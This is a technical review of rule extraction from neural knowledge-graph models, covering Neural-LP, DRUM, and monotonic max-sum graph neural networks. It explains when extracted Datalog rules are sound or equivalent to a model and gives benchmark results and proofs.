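In *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, Tena Cucala and colleagues construct a small Neural-LP model with a prediction threshold β of 0.75. Only one chain has a confidence above zero:

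S(x, y) ∧ S(y, z) → R(x, z), with confidence 0.5

| Dataset | Paths from a to d | Value of R(a, d) | Model predicts | Rule derives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(a, b), S(b, d) | 1 | 0.5 | nothing | R(a, d) |
| S(a, b), S(b, d), S(a, c), S(c, d) | 2 | 1 | R(a, d) | R(a, d) |

The two-fact dataset is a body dataset of the rule and shows that the rule is unsound. Extraction still returns the rule whenever γ is below 0.5.

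The same two facts show that no Datalog program without inequalities is equivalent to this model. If such a program is complete, it must derive R(a, d) from the larger dataset. Replacing c by b throughout that dataset leaves only S(a, b) and S(b, d). The program still derives R(a, d), because any substitution that used c can use b instead. The model predicts nothing from these two facts, so the program is unsound. (This assumes that the program does not mention c, but one can always choose such a c.) The argument does not apply to a rule with the inequality y1 ≠ y2, which becomes false when both variables stand for b.

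For DRUM, Wang and colleagues use nearly the same counterexample as for Neural-LP, in which the value of R(a, a) equals the threshold but does not exceed it. Their dataset contains R(b, b) as well as S(a, a). In their model, the tautology R(x, y) → R(x, y) also has a confidence equal to the threshold, and the same dataset shows that this rule is unsound, because the model doesn't return R(b, b).

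DRUM's weights are also non-negative, so unsound rules fail only because facts are missing. Wang and colleagues prove that a cut-off γ of at least β again excludes these rules.

The drawback is that the remaining rules explain few of the model's predictions. For DRUM, they derived less than 7% of the predictions on benchmarks from Freebase, NELL and WordNet. In a Neural-LP model with three steps, the confidence of a chain is a product of seven weights. If each weight is 0.5, the product is about 0.008, and a cut-off of 0.01 excludes the chain. The model can still predict a fact by adding up many weak matches, so the extracted rules can miss it. At β = 0.5, the extracted rules derived none of the predicted facts on any of the twelve Neural-LP benchmarks.

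### Versions with an exact set of rules

The gap comes from counting, so Tena Cucala and colleagues replaced every sum in the model with a maximum. In the resulting model, *max-Neural-LP*, the value of a fact is the highest confidence of any matching chain, however many times that chain matches. In the example with a, b, c and d, R(a, d) gets 0.5 on both datasets, so the model does not predict it on either.

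This makes the rules extracted at γ = β equivalent to the model. If a fact's value exceeds β, some single matching chain has a confidence above β, so extraction keeps that chain. Conversely, if an extracted chain matches, the fact's value is at least the chain's confidence, which exceeds β.

The loss of expressive power did not reduce the model's performance much on the benchmarks. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predictions that are true) with recall (the share of true facts that the model predicts). Max-Neural-LP had a higher F1 score than Neural-LP on eleven of the twelve benchmarks, though often by less than one point. The largest difference was on one of the NELL benchmarks, where F1 rose from 12.3% to 60.7%. Both models did badly on WordNet, with F1 scores below 17%. Training times were similar. On the largest Freebase benchmark, Neural-LP took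 91 minutes on a laptop and max-Neural-LP took 86.

In these experiments, the best prediction threshold for max-Neural-LP was typically around 0.00001. An equivalent program has to include every chain with a confidence above that threshold. There could be a great many of these chains, which may limit the benefit for human readers.

For DRUM, Wang and colleagues first kept the model unchanged and extended the rule language with inequalities, as in the contact rule, so that a rule can require a given number of different matches. Finitely many such rules suffice, because a chain with enough matches exceeds the threshold on its own. They prove that, for any DRUM model, their algorithm returns an equivalent program.

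The algorithm is impractical to run because it tries every combination of match counts for all possible bodies. One WordNet benchmark has only nine predicates, but chains of up to two atoms, with each relation usable in both directions, give 342 non-empty bodies. Even if the algorithm considered only "no match" and "one match" for each body, it would have to try 2³⁴² combinations per head predicate, a number with 103 digits.

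They offer two ways around this. One is to extract rules for a particular dataset. For each fact that the model predicts there, the algorithm collects the paths that contributed to its value and turns them into a rule. These rules are sound on every dataset, and together they derive all the predictions on the chosen dataset. Extraction took less than three minutes on each benchmark. The authors concede that the rules, which can be long, may be hard to interpret.

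The other way is to simplify the model, in one of two degrees:

- SMDRUM takes maxima within each sub-model but still adds up the sub-models. It can't count matches, but it can combine different chains, as in bornIn(x, y) ∧ livesIn(x, y) → citizenOf(x, y). An equivalent program always exists. With the three sub-models and two-atom chains of the experiments, the time to extract it can grow with the seventh power of the number of predicates.
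- MMDRUM takes the maximum over the sub-models as well. Every rule is then a single chain, so the citizenship rule is out of reach, but extraction again took less than three minutes.

The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for six of the thirteen benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase v2 | 56.7 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| NELL v1 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| NELL v4 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
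| WordNet v2 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
| WordNet v4 | 72.9 | 67.3 | 63.4 |
| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

On Freebase and three of the four NELL benchmarks, MMDRUM stayed within two points of DRUM. On WordNet it scored 6 to 14 points lower, so counting and combining chains seems useful there. On NELL v1, MMDRUM made no false predictions but found only 19% of the true facts. It did better than DRUM on Family, a dataset of relatives.

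The Family rules are a good reminder of what an exact set of rules is for. One of the ten highest-scoring rules from MMDRUM was

sister(x, z) ∧ sister(z, y) → sister(x, y)

In a dataset where Ann is Beth's sister and Beth is Ann's, the rule derives that Ann is her own sister when x and y are both Ann. This shows that the rule is false, but not that it is unsound. The extracted program is equivalent to the model, so the model must also predict sister(Ann, Ann) on this dataset, and a user who finds the rule odd has found a mistake in the model.

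### Counterexamples as training data

A counterexample can also help correct a network, because it identifies an input and the output that the network should have given. Hara and Watanabe tested this idea, which they trace to Dana Angluin's 1987 work, in which a teacher responds to a learner's wrong hypothesis with a counterexample, and to a 2006 method for synthesising programs.

The experiment used two simple tasks on directed graphs. In edge reversal, the network should output the pair (x, y) exactly when there is an edge from y to x. In edge symmetrisation, an edge in either direction is enough. Each network had three hidden nodes and was trained on a single graph with three objects for at most 600 updates. After every 200 updates, a checker compared the network with the target rule. Training stopped if the checker accepted the network. If the checker found a counterexample, half of the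 runs added it to the training data, and the other half continued training without it.

The exact checker could answer the question because the tasks are small. The output for a pair depends on only four facts: whether there is an edge in each direction, and whether each of the two objects is red. These give 16 cases, and showing that the network is right in all 16 proves that it is right on graphs of any size.

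Two weaker checkers served as comparisons. One looked for errors only on eight fixed graphs with four objects each. The other tested general properties of the target, such as whether adding an edge ever removes an output. The table shows the results of ten runs per setting.

| Task | Checker | Correct networks accepted, without feedback | Correct networks accepted, with feedback | Wrong networks accepted, with feedback |
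|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | exact | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Reversal | eight graphs | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Reversal | properties | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Symmetrisation | exact | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Symmetrisation | eight graphs | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Symmetrisation | properties | 2 | 2 | 8 |

With the exact checker, feedback raised the number of correct networks from 5 to 8 for reversal and from 2 to 5 for symmetrisation. Over only ten runs, a difference of three could be due to chance, although the number rose in both tasks. It is a little surprising that the weaker checker, which used eight graphs, led to more correct networks for symmetrisation than the exact one. Hara and Watanabe attribute this to the choice of counterexamples and the short training. But the weaker checker also accepted two wrong networks for reversal, because agreement on eight graphs does not prove that a network is correct.

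*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) reports that language models also became substantially better at inferring regular expressions, which are patterns for text, when a verifier gave them counterexamples, especially in clusters.

The exact checker of Hara and Watanabe required the complete target, which nobody has for the missing facts of a knowledge graph. Making one chosen rule sound should require less, because the rule itself supplies the correction. If the rule derives a fact on some dataset and the network doesn't predict it, one could train the network on that dataset with that fact as the target. The difficulty would be finding these counterexamples and knowing when none are left.

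## Proving a rule sound with finitely many datasets

For a monotonic network, testing finitely many datasets is enough to prove that a rule has no counterexamples. If a rule has any counterexample, then one of its body datasets is also a counterexample. Ignoring the names of the constants, a rule has only a few body datasets, and a rule with three variables has at most five. Running the network on each of them either refutes the rule or proves it sound on every dataset.

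### Adding facts and renaming constants

The test needs a network with two properties:

- Adding facts never removes a prediction: if D ⊆ D′, then T_N(D) ⊆ T_N(D′).
- Renaming constants changes only the names in the output, as long as different constants get different new names.

Every graph neural network described so far has the renaming property. Monotonicity is a stronger requirement, and the 0.4k network does not meet it because it stops outputting U(a) when a gains a second neighbour with B.

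Tena Cucala and colleagues (2023) define a class of networks that are always monotonic, which they call monotonic max-sum networks. Such a network meets these conditions:

- The matrices A and B contain no negative numbers. Biases may be negative.
- Each layer aggregates by maximum, by sum, or by the sum of the k largest values for some fixed k.
- The activation function never decreases as its input grows, never outputs a negative number, and has no upper limit.
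- A channel becomes 1 when its value reaches the threshold.

ReLU satisfies the third condition. The sigmoid function does not, because its output never exceeds 1. Whether the output has an upper limit matters only later, for counting neighbours.

To see why these networks are monotonic, compare a run on D with a run on a larger dataset D′. The claim is that after every layer, each node of D has at least as high a value in each channel in the run on D′ as in the run on D. Before the first layer this is true because new facts can only turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose it is true before some layer. Then it is also true after that layer:

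1. The node's own values are at least as high as before, and multiplying them by non-negative weights preserves this.
2. The node keeps all its old neighbours, whose values are at least as high as before, and may gain new ones. A new neighbour adds zero or more to a sum, and it cannot lower a maximum.
3. The bias is the same in both runs.
4. The activation function preserves the order of its inputs.

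After the last layer, a value that reached the threshold on D also reaches it on D′, so the network repeats every prediction.

Step 2 would fail if values could be negative. Suppose a first layer gave the value −1 to every node without A, and a second layer summed the neighbours' values. Each new neighbour without A would then lower the sum by 1, even though no weight is negative. Step 2 also fails for mean aggregation, even with non-negative values, because a new neighbour with value 0 can lower the mean. Mean networks therefore need a different test.

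### The test and its proof

Let r be a rule with n variables, no constants and head H. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that the following procedure decides whether r is sound for a monotonic max-sum network.

1. Choose n constants.
2. Take each substitution ν of these constants for the variables that makes the rule's inequalities true.
3. Run the network on the body dataset that ν produces, and check whether it predicts Hν.

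The rule is sound exactly when the network predicts Hν every time. If it fails once, that body dataset is a counterexample.

The other half of the proof has to show that passing the test is enough for every dataset, however large. The book rule for the version with WrittenBy as an ordinary predicate is a convenient example:

Author(x, y1) ∧ WrittenBy(y2, x) ∧ Likes(y1) → Recommend(y2)

Suppose this rule has passed the test and derives Recommend(Anna Karenina) from a catalogue D with millions of facts. The proof shows that the network also predicts this fact on D.

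1. The rule fired because some substitution μ matched its body. The matching facts are Author(Tolstoy, War and Peace), WrittenBy(Anna Karenina, Tolstoy) and Likes(War and Peace).
2. Rename Tolstoy to a, *War and Peace* to b and *Anna Karenina* to c. The three facts become Author(a, b), WrittenBy(c, a) and Likes(b), which is one of the body datasets in the test.
3. By assumption, the network predicts Recommend(c) on this body dataset.
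4. Undo the renaming. The network therefore predicts Recommend(Anna Karenina) on the three original facts.
5. Add the rest of the catalogue. By monotonicity, the prediction remains.

The same argument works for any rule. A rule with n variables can match at most n different constants at once, so the matching facts are always a renamed copy of some body dataset. Renaming keeps different constants different, so inequalities stay true. If B is the set of body atoms, the argument goes from Hν ∈ T_N(Bν) to Hμ ∈ T_N(Bμ), and then to Hμ ∈ T_N(D).

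For the two-layer book network, the test takes five runs. The value of Recommend at the constant for y2 is 0.7 when all three variables stand for different constants, when only y1 and y2 coincide, and when only x and y1 coincide. It is 1.4 when x and y2 coincide, whether or not y1 coincides with them. All five values exceed the threshold of 0.5, so the rule is sound.

Morris and colleagues (2024) use the same test on single channels of networks with some negative weights, provided the channel behaves monotonically. Morris and colleagues (2025) extend it to rules whose head is a link between two constants.

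### Two variables for one constant

It is tempting to run the network only on the body dataset in which every variable has its own constant. With sum aggregation this can give the wrong answer. Consider the rule

R(x, y) ∧ R(x, z) ∧ A(y) ∧ A(z) → U(x)

and a one-layer network that counts neighbours with A. Its only non-zero weight is 1, from a neighbour's A to the node's own U. The biases are 0, the activation function is ReLU and the threshold is 2. The rule seems to describe this network well, since it mentions two neighbours with A. There are five ways to decide which of its variables share a constant:

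| Variables that coincide | Body dataset | Value of U at a | Network predicts U(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | R(a, b), R(a, c), A(b), A(c) | 2 | yes |
| x and y | R(a, a), R(a, c), A(a), A(c) | 2 | yes |
| x and z | R(a, b), R(a, a), A(b), A(a) | 2 | yes |
| y and z | R(a, b), A(b) | 1 | no |
| all three | R(a, a), A(a) | 1 | no |

The rule is unsound because, when y and z stand for the same neighbour, it still fires but the network counts only one neighbour. Adding y ≠ z to the body removes the last two rows from the test. The three remaining datasets all score 2, so the rule with the inequality is sound.

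With three constants for three variables there are 27 substitutions, but many of them differ only in the names of the constants, and the network treats those alike. All that matters is which variables coincide. The number of cases is therefore the number of ways to divide the variables into groups:

| Variables in the rule | Substitutions | Cases to test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 27 | 5 |
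| 4 | 256 | 15 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 52 |

A rule with ten variables has 115,975 cases. Each case requires running the network on a graph with at most ten nodes, so checking them all is still feasible. Each inequality in the rule reduces the number of cases.

### Why max networks need only one dataset

If every layer aggregates by maximum, it is enough to check the rule on the body dataset that assigns a different constant to each variable, because merging constants also preserves the network's predictions.

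A *homomorphism* from D to D′ is a mapping h from constants to constants such that replacing every constant in D by its image gives only facts in D′. It may map two constants to the same one, and D′ may contain further facts. A network is *monotonic under homomorphisms* if every such h also maps the facts in T_N(D) to facts in T_N(D′). This property covers adding facts and renaming or merging constants.

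Datalog rules without inequalities or constants have this property too. In an example from Tena Cucala and colleagues (2022), the rule A(x) ∧ R(x, y) → S(x, y) derives S(a, b) from A(a) and R(a, b). Replacing both a and b with c turns these facts into A(c) and R(c, c), from which the rule derives S(c, c). The same replacement turns S(a, b) into S(c, c).

A max network behaves like such a rule because merging nodes cannot lower a maximum. The merged node has all the facts of the nodes it replaces, and each node's neighbours remain, perhaps under other names, with values at least as high. A sum can fall, however, because merging two neighbours that each contribute 1 may leave one neighbour that contributes 1.

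The proof of the shorter test, also by Tena Cucala and colleagues, uses a homomorphism instead of the renaming step. Suppose the network predicts the head on the body dataset in which each variable has a different constant, and the rule matches some dataset D under a substitution μ. Map the constant for each variable x to the constant that μ assigns to x. This mapping is well defined because no two variables share a constant, and it is a homomorphism because it sends every fact in the body dataset to a fact in D. The network therefore also predicts the head on D, with the constants that μ assigns.

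Rules that describe a max network therefore don't need inequalities. If a rule with inequalities is sound, the network must predict the rule's head on the body dataset that gives each variable a different constant, since every inequality is true there. By the shorter test, the rule is then also sound without the inequalities.

### Tree-shaped rules and complete programs

The test checks one rule at a time, and there are infinitely many Datalog rules, so finding a program that accounts for every prediction requires knowing which rules to try. Because of how a network passes information along edges, only rules with tree-shaped bodies need to be tried.

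For a two-layer network, the triangle rule R(x, y) ∧ R(y, z) ∧ R(z, x) → U(x) is sound only if the shorter rule R(x, y) ∧ R(y, z) → U(x) is also sound. The constant for x receives information from the constant for y and, through it, from the constant for z, but the edge that closes the triangle would need a third layer to affect the value at x. The shorter rule derives everything the triangle rule derives. Adding layers does not let the network detect the triangle, because it cannot distinguish a walk around a cycle from a long enough path with the same facts along it.

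A rule is *tree-like* if its body forms a tree with the head variable as the root. Each binary atom leads from a variable to its child, every variable except the root has exactly one parent, and unary atoms may appear anywhere. The book rule with WrittenBy(y2, x) is tree-like because y2 is the root, x is its child and y1 is the child of x. The original book rule is not tree-like because no atom leads away from its head variable y2. A rule with an empty body also counts as tree-like, and it derives its head for every constant in the dataset.

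For max networks, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2023) prove that the sound tree-like rules up to a certain size form a program equivalent to the network. (The theorem concerns unary facts. Adding R(x, y) → R(x, y) for each binary predicate accounts for the links, which the canonical encoding returns unchanged.) The proof turns any single prediction into a rule:

1. Suppose the network predicts U(a) on a dataset D. At the node for a, look at each layer, colour and channel, and keep one neighbour that has the largest value there.
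2. Do the same for each neighbour kept, with one layer fewer, until no layers are left.
3. Replace the constants in the facts about these nodes by variables, using a new variable for each visit to a node. This gives the body of a tree-like rule with the head U(x).

The rule derives U(a) on D, because its body came from D. It also passes the test, because each maximum in the calculation has the same value on the body dataset as on D. The rule is therefore sound, and a sound rule like this exists for every prediction.

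The size limit follows from step 1. With c binary predicates, at most k channels per layer and L layers, the root needs at most c × k × L children, their children need at most c × k × (L − 1) each, and so on. With three binary predicates, ten channels and two layers, the root can have up to 60 children with up to 30 children each, so one rule can have up to 1,861 variables. The number of such rules is finite but extremely large.

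Conversely, every program of tree-like rules without inequalities has an equivalent max network. Tena Cucala and colleagues construct one in which each channel records whether a particular tree-like condition is true at a node. For a condition with n parts, the channel adds n values, each 0 or 1, and a bias of 1 − n. ReLU then gives 1 if all the parts are true and 0 otherwise. For each rule head, the last layer adds the values of the conditions that imply it and compares the sum with a threshold of 1, so the head is derived if at least one of those conditions is true.

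Max networks and these programs can thus express exactly the same things, but perhaps not at the same size. The construction gives the network a channel for every possible condition, including those the program doesn't use. The proven upper bound is about 10⁷⁹ channels for two binary predicates, ten unary predicates, and trees of depth two whose root has at most four children, each with at most two children of its own.

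### How many neighbours matter under sum

With sum aggregation, it is less obvious that an equivalent program exists, because any number of neighbours may contribute to a node's sum, while a rule has a fixed number of variables. Tena Cucala and colleagues resolve this by showing that neighbours beyond a certain number do not change the predictions.

In the counting network with threshold 2, a node with 100 neighbours that have A gets the value 100. If the network added up only the two largest contributions, the node would get 2, which also reaches the threshold. The number of neighbours that a layer needs is its *capacity*. For layer ℓ of a sum network, it is

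C_ℓ = (β_ℓ − b_ℓ) / (w_ℓ × ε_ℓ), rounded up to a whole number.

Here b_ℓ is the smallest bias, w_ℓ is the smallest non-zero weight, and ε_ℓ is the smallest non-zero value that any channel can have before the layer. The target β_ℓ is the smallest whole number for which the activation function outputs at least α_ℓ. In the last layer, α is the threshold. For each earlier layer, α_{ℓ−1} = (β_ℓ − b_ℓ) / w_ℓ, which is high enough for a single node to reach the next layer's target on its own.

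The formula assumes the worst case: the node starts from the lowest bias, and every neighbour contributes as little as possible. Even then, C_ℓ contributing neighbours are enough to reach the target. These are the values for the counting network and for the two-layer book network, whose calculation starts with the second layer:

| Network and layer | α | β | b | w | ε | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
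| Counting network | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Book network, layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.43, rounded up to 2 |
| Book network, layer 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.375, rounded up to 2 |

A capacity is an upper limit on the number of neighbours that matter, and the true number may be smaller. The capacity is exact for the counting network but too high for the book network, where one liked book is enough to give its author 0.7 and one such author is enough for a recommendation.

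The hardest quantity to obtain is ε, because it requires the smallest nonzero value a channel can take, and in deeper layers a channel can take infinitely many values, depending on the dataset. This step requires an activation function with no upper limit, which ensures that only finitely many of the possible values lie below any given number. An algorithm can therefore list them in increasing order. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that their algorithm always terminates, but leave its running time open.

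Once the capacities are known, the argument for max networks also applies here, with a change to step 1. Instead of keeping only the largest neighbour, step 1 keeps as many of the largest neighbours as the capacity allows and adds inequalities requiring them to be different. The resulting program contains all sound tree-like rules up to a size limit that now also grows with the capacity. These rules may include inequalities between children of the same variable.

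For the counting network, the limit is four children. If all the children have to be different, there are 280 possible bodies: four sets of labels for x, times 70 ways to choose up to four children that each have A, U, both or neither. With the head U(x), exactly 140 of these bodies give a sound rule, namely those with at least two children that have A. One short rule subsumes them all:

R(x, y) ∧ R(x, z) ∧ A(y) ∧ A(z) ∧ y ≠ z → U(x)

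Together with R(x, y) → R(x, y), this rule is equivalent to the network.

The equivalent program can be harder to read than this. If the weight in the counting network were 0.001 and the threshold 1, the capacity would be 1,000. A complete program would then need a rule with 1,000 neighbours and 499,500 inequalities to make them all different. The condition is easy to understand as "at least 1,000 neighbours with A", but Datalog has no shorter way to write it.

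### What extraction costs in practice

Testing one given rule takes little computation, but finding all sound rules takes a lot. For max-sum networks, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2023) present their result as proof that extraction is possible in principle and leave a practical procedure to later work. Morris and colleagues (2024) tested all rules with up to two body atoms on some benchmarks, but they found this intractable on benchmarks with many predicates, where they tested only rules with one body atom.

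For max networks, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2022) extracted rules from models trained on the same twelve Freebase, NELL and WordNet benchmarks later used for Neural-LP. Since a single body dataset is enough, one run of the network on it shows which heads, across all predicates, are sound for that body. The algorithm also leaves out any rule that follows from one it has already found. Even with these two shortcuts, they extracted only rules with at most two body atoms.

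The table shows the number of rules found on six of the benchmarks and the share of missing true facts that the network and the rules recovered.

| Benchmark | Rules with one body atom | Rules with two body atoms | Recall of the network | Recall of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase v1 | 2,102 | 41,341 | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Freebase v4 | 8,464 | 82,003 | 35.1% | 32.7% |
| NELL v1 | 149 | 215 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
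| NELL v3 | 2,308 | 5,085 | 55.3% | 51.1% |
| WordNet v1 | 19 | 3 | 62.8% | 61.7% |
| WordNet v4 | 20 | 54 | 58.0% | 57.6% |

Across all twelve benchmarks, the rules lost less than two percentage points of recall on average, and never more than about four. Short rules therefore accounted for nearly all the correct predictions, although the theorem allows rules with thousands of atoms. These results are much better than those of extracting rules from unmodified Neural-LP and DRUM models. A person could read the whole list of rules for WordNet, but the list for Freebase v4 has over 90,000 rules, which is too many to read.

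The proof of equivalence for max networks also gives a way to explain a single prediction without the list. One traces the largest values back from the predicted fact, and the facts found along the way give a sound rule that derives it. It is an open question whether all of the rule's conditions are necessary.

The same experiments also show how much soundness differs from agreement on one dataset. AnyBURL, a system that mines rules from data without training a network, produced 2,812 rules for Freebase v1. Of these, 252 were tree-like, and 72 of the tree-like rules were sound for the max network. For 1,371 of AnyBURL's rules, the network predicted every fact the rule derived on the incomplete test dataset. Some of these 1,371 rules may have derived nothing there, which would count as agreement.

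Non-negative weights and max aggregation may also reduce accuracy. The max networks were more accurate than both DRUM and AnyBURL on four of the twelve benchmarks, three of them from NELL. On one WordNet benchmark they reached 64%, against 77% for DRUM. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restrictions, because the three systems differ in many other ways.

### Which logics match which kinds of monotonicity

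The results so far start from an architecture, such as non-negative weights with max aggregation, and derive the matching rules. *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Wałęga and Cuenca Grau, 2026) starts from the network's behaviour instead. It shows that the kinds of changes to a graph that never remove a prediction determine the logic that describes the network, whatever its weights.

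The logics are fragments of graded modal logic, which describes a node by its labels and its neighbours. For example, the formula ◇≥2 A is true at a node with at least two neighbours labelled A. The fragments differ in whether they allow counting and negation.

| Changes that never remove a prediction | Matching logic | Example of a condition | Matching networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding new nodes, with their labels and edges, while the old part of the graph stays exactly as it was | counting allowed, "not" only in front of labels | the node lacks A and has at least two neighbours with B | monotonic layers after a first step that recodes each node's own labels |
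| Also adding labels and edges to the old part | counting allowed, no "not" | at least two neighbours with B | monotonic layers |
| Also merging nodes | neither counting nor "not" | some neighbour with B | monotonic layers with max aggregation |

The last two rows correspond to the two versions of the body-dataset test. The first row is new here. A network of that kind can withdraw a prediction when a node gains a label, so describing it requires negated atoms, which the Datalog rules in this report do not have. None of the three logics can express "exactly two neighbours with B" or "an even number of neighbours".

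The proof replaces the capacity calculation with a more general argument. An L-layer network gives the same answer at a node as at the root of a tree that lists all walks of up to L steps from that node, so the set of trees it accepts fully describes the network. This set is usually infinite, but Wałęga and Cuenca Grau prove that it has finitely many *minimal* trees, which are accepted trees that contain no smaller accepted tree. Each minimal tree becomes one formula, and the network accepts a node exactly when at least one of these formulas is true there. The counting network has one minimal tree, a root with two children that have A, which corresponds to the single rule found above.

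There are only finitely many minimal trees because no minimal tree fits inside another, and any infinite sequence of trees of limited height contains a tree that fits inside a later one. The second fact is a theorem, proved by induction on height. Trees of height 0 are single nodes, of which there are only finitely many kinds. A taller tree consists of a root and a list of shorter trees, and Higman's lemma extends the property from the shorter trees to lists of them. The theorem is false without a limit on height, but the trees here have height at most L because a network with L layers only uses information from within L steps.

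This adds three things to the earlier results. A monotonic network has a finite equivalent description even if its activation function has an upper limit, as the sigmoid does, which the capacity argument excluded. The same is true of a network with some negative weights, as long as its predictions in fact survive the changes in question. And every monotonic network, however its designer achieved this, has an equivalent with non-negative weights. (The paper's definition of networks with non-negative weights requires only that the activation function never decrease. As the example with the value −1 shows, sum aggregation also needs values that are never negative.)

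In theory, then, a designer who wants a monotonic network can require non-negative weights without losing anything, and anyone can check this condition by looking at the matrices. The equivalence does not guarantee that training will find the non-negative version, or that it will be of a similar size. The argument about minimal trees also does not bound their number or size, whereas the capacity gives an explicit bound.

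The theorems cover predictions about single nodes in undirected graphs with one kind of edge. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau expect directed edges to need only minor changes, but they leave out edge features, so the results as stated don't cover knowledge graphs with several relations.

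## Rules about links between two entities

Many facts missing from a knowledge graph are links, such as who wrote a book. A network with the canonical encoding cannot predict them, because the binary facts in its output are exactly those in its input. A rule with a binary head is therefore sound for such a network only if the head appears in the body. For example, Author(x, y) → WrittenBy(y, x) is unsound for all of these networks, since none derives WrittenBy(b, a) from Author(a, b).

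A neural network can predict new links either by using nodes that represent pairs of constants or by computing a score from the vectors of two nodes. This choice largely determines which rules can be sound.

### A node for every linked pair

Tena Cucala and colleagues (2022) used pair nodes. Their encoding builds the graph as follows:

- Every constant has a node. If two constants a and b occur together in a binary fact, the ordered pairs (a, b) and (b, a) each have a node too.
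- Every predicate has a channel, including the binary ones. The fact Author(a, b) puts a 1 in the Author channel of node (a, b).
- Edges come in four colours, whatever the relations in the data. Colour 1 joins a pair to its first constant, colour 2 joins it to its second constant, colour 3 joins it to the reversed pair, and colour 4 joins the two constants.

The book dataset has three constants and two Author facts, so its graph has three constant nodes and four pair nodes. No fact contains both novels, so the graph has no node for that pair.

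Links are now values in channels, so a network can change them. Suppose a one-layer network uses the edges of colour 3 to copy each pair's Author value into the WrittenBy channel of the reversed pair. Given Author(Dostoevsky, The Idiot), it puts a 1 in the WrittenBy channel of the node (The Idiot, Dostoevsky), and decoding turns this into WrittenBy(The Idiot, Dostoevsky).

As Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues show in *From monotonic graph neural networks to datalog and back* (2026), one can write the encoding and decoding as rules too. Let g(a, b) be a name for the node of the pair (a, b). The example then needs these rules:

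1. Encoding: Author(x, y) → U_Author(g(x, y)) and Author(x, y) → E3(g(y, x), g(x, y)).
2. Network: E3(v, w) ∧ U_Author(w) → U_WrittenBy(v).
3. Decoding: U_WrittenBy(g(x, y)) → WrittenBy(x, y).

Applying the three steps in this order gives Author(x, y) → WrittenBy(y, x). The term g(x, y) is not part of plain Datalog, but combining the steps removes it.

A rule r about the original data is sound if T_r(D) ⊆ T_dec(T_N(T_enc(D))) for every dataset D, where T_enc applies the encoding rules, T_N applies the network, and T_dec applies the decoding rules. Soundness depends on the whole pipeline, so a different encoding can make a rule sound or unsound even if the network's weights stay the same. It does not depend on how the network behaves on graphs that no dataset produces, such as one where a pair has no reversed partner.

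With this encoding, the pipeline can predict a link between a and b only if the input already contains some link between them. The transitivity rule R(x, y) ∧ R(y, z) → R(x, z) is therefore unsound whatever the network's weights. On a dataset containing only R(a, b) and R(b, c), the rule derives R(a, c), but the graph has no node for the pair (a, c), so the pipeline cannot predict this link.

Tena Cucala and colleagues (2022) suspected that this limit explained the low recall of their max networks, so they split the test data again, this time hiding a link only if its two constants still appeared together in another fact.

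| Benchmark | Recall on the usual split | Recall when hidden links join linked constants |
|---|---|---|
| Freebase v1 | 32.7% | 74.0% |
| Freebase v4 | 35.1% | 79.7% |
| NELL v1 | 80.0% | 98.8% |
| NELL v4 | 57.2% | 62.4% |
| WordNet v3 | 28.3% | 98.9% |

Recall rose on all twelve benchmarks, though only slightly on NELL v4. The paper's networks significantly outperformed DRUM and AnyBURL on this split, but its table omits those two systems' results because the split gives the paper's networks an unfair advantage.

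One could instead create a node for every pair of constants, linked or not. A dataset with 10,000 constants would then need 100 million pair nodes. Tena Cucala and colleagues (2026) add that any gain in what the pipeline can express would come from the encoding, since the network stays the same.

An older encoding by Liu and colleagues has only one node per pair. It puts the two constants in a fixed order, such as alphabetical, and has separate channels for the two directions of each relation. This saves nodes, but renaming the constants can change the predictions, because a link may move to a different channel. Proving a rule sound would therefore require testing each body dataset with its constants in every possible order.

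### Scoring a pair of vectors

The more common method keeps the canonical encoding and changes only the decoding. After the last layer, a *scoring function* f computes a number f(R, h, t) from a relation R and the vectors h and t of the nodes for constants a and b. The model predicts R(a, b) if this number is at least a threshold. It does this for every pair of constants in the dataset, so it can link constants that share no fact. The original R-GCN predicted links this way.

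Morris and colleagues (2025) extended the theory of sound rules to these models. Two of the scoring functions they study are

- DistMult: f(R, h, t) = Σ_i h_i r_i t_i
- RESCAL: f(R, h, t) = Σ_i Σ_j h_i M_ij t_j

Each relation has its own learned vector r in DistMult and its own learned matrix M in RESCAL. DistMult multiplies each channel of h only by the same channel of t, whereas RESCAL can combine any channel of h with any channel of t. With 50 channels, a relation has 50 parameters in DistMult and 2,500 in RESCAL.

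The model's output contains only the links that score high enough. It can therefore omit links that are in the input, so even the rule R(x, y) → R(x, y) may be unsound, although it is sound for every network under the canonical decoding.

Proving soundness with finitely many datasets requires the whole model to be monotonic. In a monotonic max-sum network, adding facts never lowers any value in a node's vector, and no value is negative. The score must also never fall when these values rise. This holds for DistMult if all entries of r are non-negative, and for RESCAL if all entries of M are, because each term of the score is then a product of non-negative numbers, so raising a value in h or t cannot lower the sum.

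No choice of parameters makes TransE, another popular scoring function, monotonic. Its score is −‖h + r − t‖, the negative distance between h + r and t. For any r, we can choose a t that is 0 in some channel and an h large enough to make h + r positive there. Raising h in that channel then increases the distance and lowers the score.

According to Morris and colleagues, all distance-based scoring functions have this problem. ComplEx, which uses complex numbers, has a similar problem because its score subtracts one product from others. Setting some of its imaginary parts to zero would solve this, but Morris and colleagues considered the result too limited to use. Non-negative parameters work for RESCAL, DistMult and eleven other families.

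### Testing a rule about links

The test for monotonic networks carries over: build every body dataset and check that the model predicts the head. Morris and colleagues illustrate it with the rule

P1(x, y) ∧ U1(x) → P2(x, y)

There are two cases to test: one in which x and y differ and one in which they coincide.

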